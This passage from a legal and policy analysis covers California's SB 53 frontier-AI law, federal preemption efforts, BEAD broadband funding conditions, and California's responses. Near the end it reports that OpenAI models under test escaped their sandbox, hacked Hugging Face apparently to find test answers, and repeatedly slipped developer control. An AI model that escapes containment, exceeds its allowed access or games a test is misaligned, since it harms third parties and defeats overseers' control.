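
California has also faced a dispute, separate from the AI threat, over the $1.42 billion award. Condition 50 of NTIA's general terms for BEAD grants requires states that accept the money to agree not to enforce their own broadband rules, including those on affordability, reliability and net neutrality, against internet providers that receive BEAD funds. According to Dayen, the promise lasts 14 years, covers the providers' whole business in the state, and also applies to laws passed later. Newsom had until November 1 to decide whether to accept.

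Condition 50 concerns internet service, not AI, and NTIA wrote it before Trump signed the order. California would not have to stop enforcing SB 53 if it accepted the condition, and refusing it would not protect the law from the AI condition. But agencies could use the clause as a model for the non-enforcement promises in the second part of section 5.

### Whether the AI condition would be lawful

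Congress may attach conditions to money it gives to states. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5 percent of highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The Court said such conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. They also must not force states to act unconstitutionally or put so much pressure on them that it amounts to compulsion.

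The last requirement would not help California much. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court found compulsion where Congress threatened to withhold all of a state's federal funding for Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes. That funding made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget. A loss of $0.44 billion would be a far smaller share of California's budget.

The link between the condition and the money looks much weaker. Congress created BEAD to connect places without adequate internet service. Trump anticipated this objection and told Commerce to explain how a patchwork of AI laws threatens BEAD-funded networks and the AI applications that depend on them. That argument might work for a state law that discouraged companies from offering AI services over rural connections. It is less convincing for SB 53, because a developer's published safety plan has no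 obvious effect on laying cable in rural areas.

California could also argue that the condition is unclear. The states submitted their BEAD plans without notice that an AI law might disqualify them, and Commerce still has not identified which laws would. The Supreme Court held in *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981) that Congress must state grant conditions unambiguously, so that states know what they are accepting. The government could reply that Commerce would publish the list of laws before releasing the remaining money, and that any state could then decline the money.

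The first question, before any of these tests, is whether Congress imposed the condition at all. The BEAD statute divides the money among the states by a formula based mainly on how many places lack service. It lists permitted uses, such as connecting schools and libraries, mapping coverage and helping people get online, and it lets the head of NTIA approve other uses that serve the program's goals. It does not mention AI laws. The government would probably do best to argue that this discretion over uses includes some discretion over recipients, but deciding what a grant may pay for is different from deciding what laws a recipient may have. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that the president could not withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities without authority from Congress.

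The history of the moratorium also weakens the government's case. In 2025 the Senate considered tying broadband money to state AI laws, then voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Courts draw only cautious conclusions from failed proposals, but this one makes it harder to argue that Congress had already given Commerce this power in 2021. Trump ordered the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law," so NTIA could narrow or drop it on legal advice.

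No court has yet had a condition to review. On March 6, NTIA postponed its guidance on how states could spend the leftover money and which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In June the agency's head, Arielle Roth, promised guidance by the end of the summer. An NTIA spokesperson later said she had meant the announcement of the new construction round, and that guidance on other uses would wait until the agency knew what the round would cost. That round could take up to 277 days, running into June 2027.

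Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* (2026) reported around the start of September that it was still unclear how Commerce would enforce the AI condition. Withholding the money would hurt the administration politically. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in February that states would keep the leftover funds, and Republican lawmakers have pressed NTIA to release them, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026).

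### The proposals in Congress

With the agencies behind schedule, the administration turned back to Congress. On March 20 the White House published the legislative recommendations that Trump had requested in the order. In the four-page document, the White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens." The recommendations did not change SB 53's legal status, and they left Congress to decide whether a duty to publish a safety plan is an undue burden.

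Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped to kill the 2025 moratorium, released a draft in March that would override state laws conflicting with its provisions. SB 53 would remain in force wherever a company could comply with both. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell proposed making the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation the main body for federal work on AI and having it help agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung argued in WLF that this would let federal agencies occupy the whole field and displace state laws by implication. That seems doubtful for SB 53, since voluntary advice ordinarily leaves states free to impose requirements.

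The Great American AI Act threatened state AI laws more directly. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft on June 4. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that target the development of AI models. States could still enforce generally applicable laws and laws about how people distribute and use AI after its release.

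This would probably suspend the central part of SB 53. A safety plan covers how a company assesses and secures a model while building it, and the reports on internal use concern models that may never reach the public. The transparency report is harder to classify because the duty begins when a company releases a model, but much of the content concerns earlier testing. California could make a better case for keeping incident reports on models already on the market. The federal duties would replace some of what the public lost, but California's Attorney General could not enforce the suspended parts for three years, or longer if Congress extended the bar.

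The draft met immediate resistance from a House commission on AI, which said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." The commission's Democratic co-chair, Valerie Foushee, opposed any preemption of state law. The AI developer Anthropic argued that courts should read preemption narrowly. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were still legislating.

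By December the leading proposals had moved away from preemption. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three bills, none of which has become law. Each would create a federal regulator within the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan, who co-wrote the three-year bar in June, now sponsors one of the three.

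Her revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so SB 53 would remain an important source of the duty to publish and follow a safety plan. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model. This is much more restrictive than anything in SB 53, but a developer could seek federal approval and still file its documents in California. The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms to third parties. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, and SB 53 would continue to apply until then. A strict enough incident-reporting rule under any of the three proposals could also qualify as a substitute for California's.

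## How California officials responded

California's leaders denounced the order on the day Trump signed it, but as of early December 2026 the state had apparently not sued over it. California has kept SB 53 in force, passed more AI laws, and accepted federal broadband money while disputing the terms. It has also sued OpenAI over the behavior of the company's unreleased models, apparently without relying on SB 53.

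### Statements on the draft and the signed order

Six days after the November draft leaked, Attorney General Rob Bonta joined a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general in a letter to Congress about the defense bill, not the draft order. They opposed the preemption clause then under discussion for the bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). They argued that states must be free to address the risks of AI by using existing laws and trying new approaches.

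Scott Wiener said that the Task Force might target his law, SB 53, according to GovTech's *Lawmakers Threaten Legal Fight Over AI Executive Order*. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) listed four recent California laws that federal agencies might challenge, including AB 2013 but not SB 53.

Newsom's response on December 11 was almost entirely a political attack. In a statement from the California Governor's Office, *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), he said that Trump and Sacks were "running a con," and his office accused Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates, a charge that would be of little use in court. The office listed laws on frontier models and catastrophic harm among those at risk, which clearly describes SB 53, but Newsom did not name the law or promise to sue.

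The White House defended the order on practical grounds. Sacks said that states had created a "confusing patchwork of regulation" and that companies needed a single federal standard, according to E&E News' *Trump goes to war with states over AI*. This argument did not answer the corruption charge, but Sacks did respond to the claim by Newsom's office that the order endangered protections for children. LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* quoted him as saying, "Kid safety, we're going to protect," and reported that he said the administration would challenge only the "most onerous" laws. The White House also said it would spare laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers, ABC News reported in June. None of these assurances clearly covers SB 53.

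Wiener argued that setting product safety rules had been a core part of state law for decades, and that Trump could not use the Justice and Commerce Departments to undermine it. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge cited the Supreme Court's pork ruling in response to Sacks, who had relied on the federal power over interstate commerce.

Wiener's argument has some force against a preemption claim, because courts are reluctant to infer that Congress meant to override state law in a field that states have long regulated. It is much less useful against a First Amendment claim, which is the more serious threat to SB 53's requirement that developers publish safety plans. The argument also applies imperfectly to SB 53, which is mostly a disclosure law.

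Wiener came closest to promising a lawsuit, saying "we will see them in court" if the administration tried to enforce the order (Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025)). Bonta, who can commit California to litigation as a state senator cannot, was more careful. "We don't sue until there's action that we can take," he said on December 12, according to KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*. His office had already sued the Trump administration 49 times that year, so his caution probably reflected a legal judgment rather than a reluctance to sue.

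The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. On the day of the signing, Wiener led 20 state lawmakers in a letter that asked members of Congress to oppose preemption and offered to help write federal AI legislation. He objects to preempting state laws before federal ones are in place. At a conference in Washington after the signing, he called it "absurd" for federal leaders to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

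### Why California has waited

A state that sues the federal government must show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen. A claim is not "ripe" if it depends on events that may never occur. In *Trump v. New York* (2020), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by a group of states to a presidential memorandum that told officials to leave immigrants without legal status out of the census count used to divide seats in the House. The officials had not yet worked out how many people they could exclude, and the Court found the case "riddled with contingencies and speculation."

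A suit by California over the AI order would face the same objection, because no federal agency has yet acted against SB 53. The order's instruction to the Justice Department to sue is especially hard to challenge in advance, because California loses nothing until the department files a case and can then raise every defense it has.

The funding threat would give California a better chance of being allowed to sue. In the sanctuary-city case, San Francisco and Santa Clara County sued before the government had withheld any money under Trump's 2017 order. The Ninth Circuit let them proceed because they faced a realistic choice between changing their policies and losing large federal grants. California could make a similar argument once Commerce listed SB 53 and tied the listing to a known sum. It might not have to wait for the government to reject an application.

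Waiting has done the state little harm so far, because SB 53 remains enforceable. Meanwhile, Bonta's office has taken less demanding steps, such as joining the multistate comment opposing the FTC's proposed policy statement.

### The broadband award

California took a similar approach in November 2026, when it had to decide whether to accept Condition 50 with its BEAD construction award. It accepted the money but said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality rules and its "carrier of last resort" rules, which require certain phone companies to serve anyone in their territory (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

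The California Public Utilities Commission set out this position in a November 2 letter and reserved the right to challenge the conditions in court. The federal agency replied that the terms of the award still control, according to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026). Neenan's *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (2026) reported that advocacy groups had urged the state to refuse the money because they feared it would otherwise lose its rules.

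The letter may have little effect by itself. Courts treat federal grants somewhat like contracts, and a party that accepts an offer usually cannot change its terms in a cover letter. But if Congress never gave the agency power to impose a condition, a state's acceptance does not create that power. California can therefore still argue that the condition was unlawful from the start, but it is now a grant recipient, and the agency could try to stop or recover its money.

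The dispute suggests that the state might respond to an AI condition on the leftover BEAD money by taking the grant, continuing to enforce SB 53, and contesting the terms afterward. That would be riskier if the agency refused to pay until the state explicitly promised not to enforce the law.

### AI laws passed in 2026

California kept legislating after the order. State legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on August 31, the last day of their session, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Some of the laws Newsom signed protect children, a subject the White House had said it would leave alone. SB 1119, for instance, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets an injured child sue.

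SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act," has no such protection. It bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said in December 2025 that Trump's complaint about a patchwork of state laws didn't bother him because he had heard it before. Business groups called the bill's definitions too broad, which is similar to the administration's objection to state AI laws.

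AB 1405 and SB 813, the laws most relevant to SB 53, create a state-recognized system for auditing AI, including independent verification organizations. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their use of outside assessors but not to hire any. Recognized auditors would make it easier for legislators to add a hiring requirement later, as Illinois legislators did in their frontier AI bill.

The order may have had more influence in other states. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new AI laws in 29 states by July 1, compared with 121 in 39 states a year earlier. States that had not passed AI laws stood to receive more BEAD money on average, but this is weak evidence that the funding threat worked, because Brennen calculated that the pattern would reverse once California passed a law.

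### SB 53's enforcement record

Bonta does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 in its first eleven months. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it." Bonta's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

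A more serious episode came in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran inside a closed network with their usual safety filters switched off. They found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected to the outside, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI said the models had apparently reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

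State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Because nobody was hurt, the incident could only have fallen under the category for models that deceive their developers, which excludes tests designed to provoke such behavior. KQED treated that exclusion as decisive, but whether it applies seems less clear, because OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, not an escape. Even if it did not apply, the state would still have had to show that the model deceived OpenAI and materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

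SB 53 did not require a report of this incident, so it is hard for a challenger to portray the law as a heavy burden on the industry. But under the *Pike* test, a challenger could cite the incident as evidence that the law does little for Californians' safety.

Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong and that he had worked to produce a bill Newsom would sign. By September he was saying that Newsom had been wrong to prefer a narrower law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a critical first step that is still at an early stage of implementation. It recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary of the incident reports it receives.

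### The suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, two months after his office confirmed that it was investigating the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its title page: the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and the state's public nuisance law. The title page does not list SB 53, and Bonta does not mention it in his introduction to the case.

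Bonta alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, involved hundreds of AI agents, and was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also says OpenAI admitted during his office's investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. He accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

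The older Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law suit Bonta's purpose better than SB 53 does. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, and SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. Using the older laws also means he doesn't have to defend SB 53. They apply to every kind of business, so they are poor targets for an order about state AI laws, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading statements to customers. OpenAI could still object that a California judge should not control research that affects the whole country.

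The state could later bring SB 53 into the case, because the Unfair Competition Law allows claims based on violations of other statutes. Bonta already alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. If those policies were part of OpenAI's published safety plan, the same facts might show a violation of SB 53. OpenAI could then argue that SB 53 compels speech or unduly burdens interstate commerce, and the San Francisco court would have to rule on that defense. The Justice Department could file a brief supporting OpenAI, but no federal official would need to take part.

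### New terms in January 2027

In early December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls its limits "speed limits." Limiting the pace of development would burden companies far more than SB 53's paperwork does, and would give the Task Force a more attractive target.

Newsom cannot serve a third term, so a new governor will take office in January 2027 and choose the head of the Office of Emergency Services, which runs SB 53's incident reporting. The attorney general whose term begins that month will decide whether to seek penalties under SB 53, and will lead the defense if the Justice Department or a developer challenges the law.
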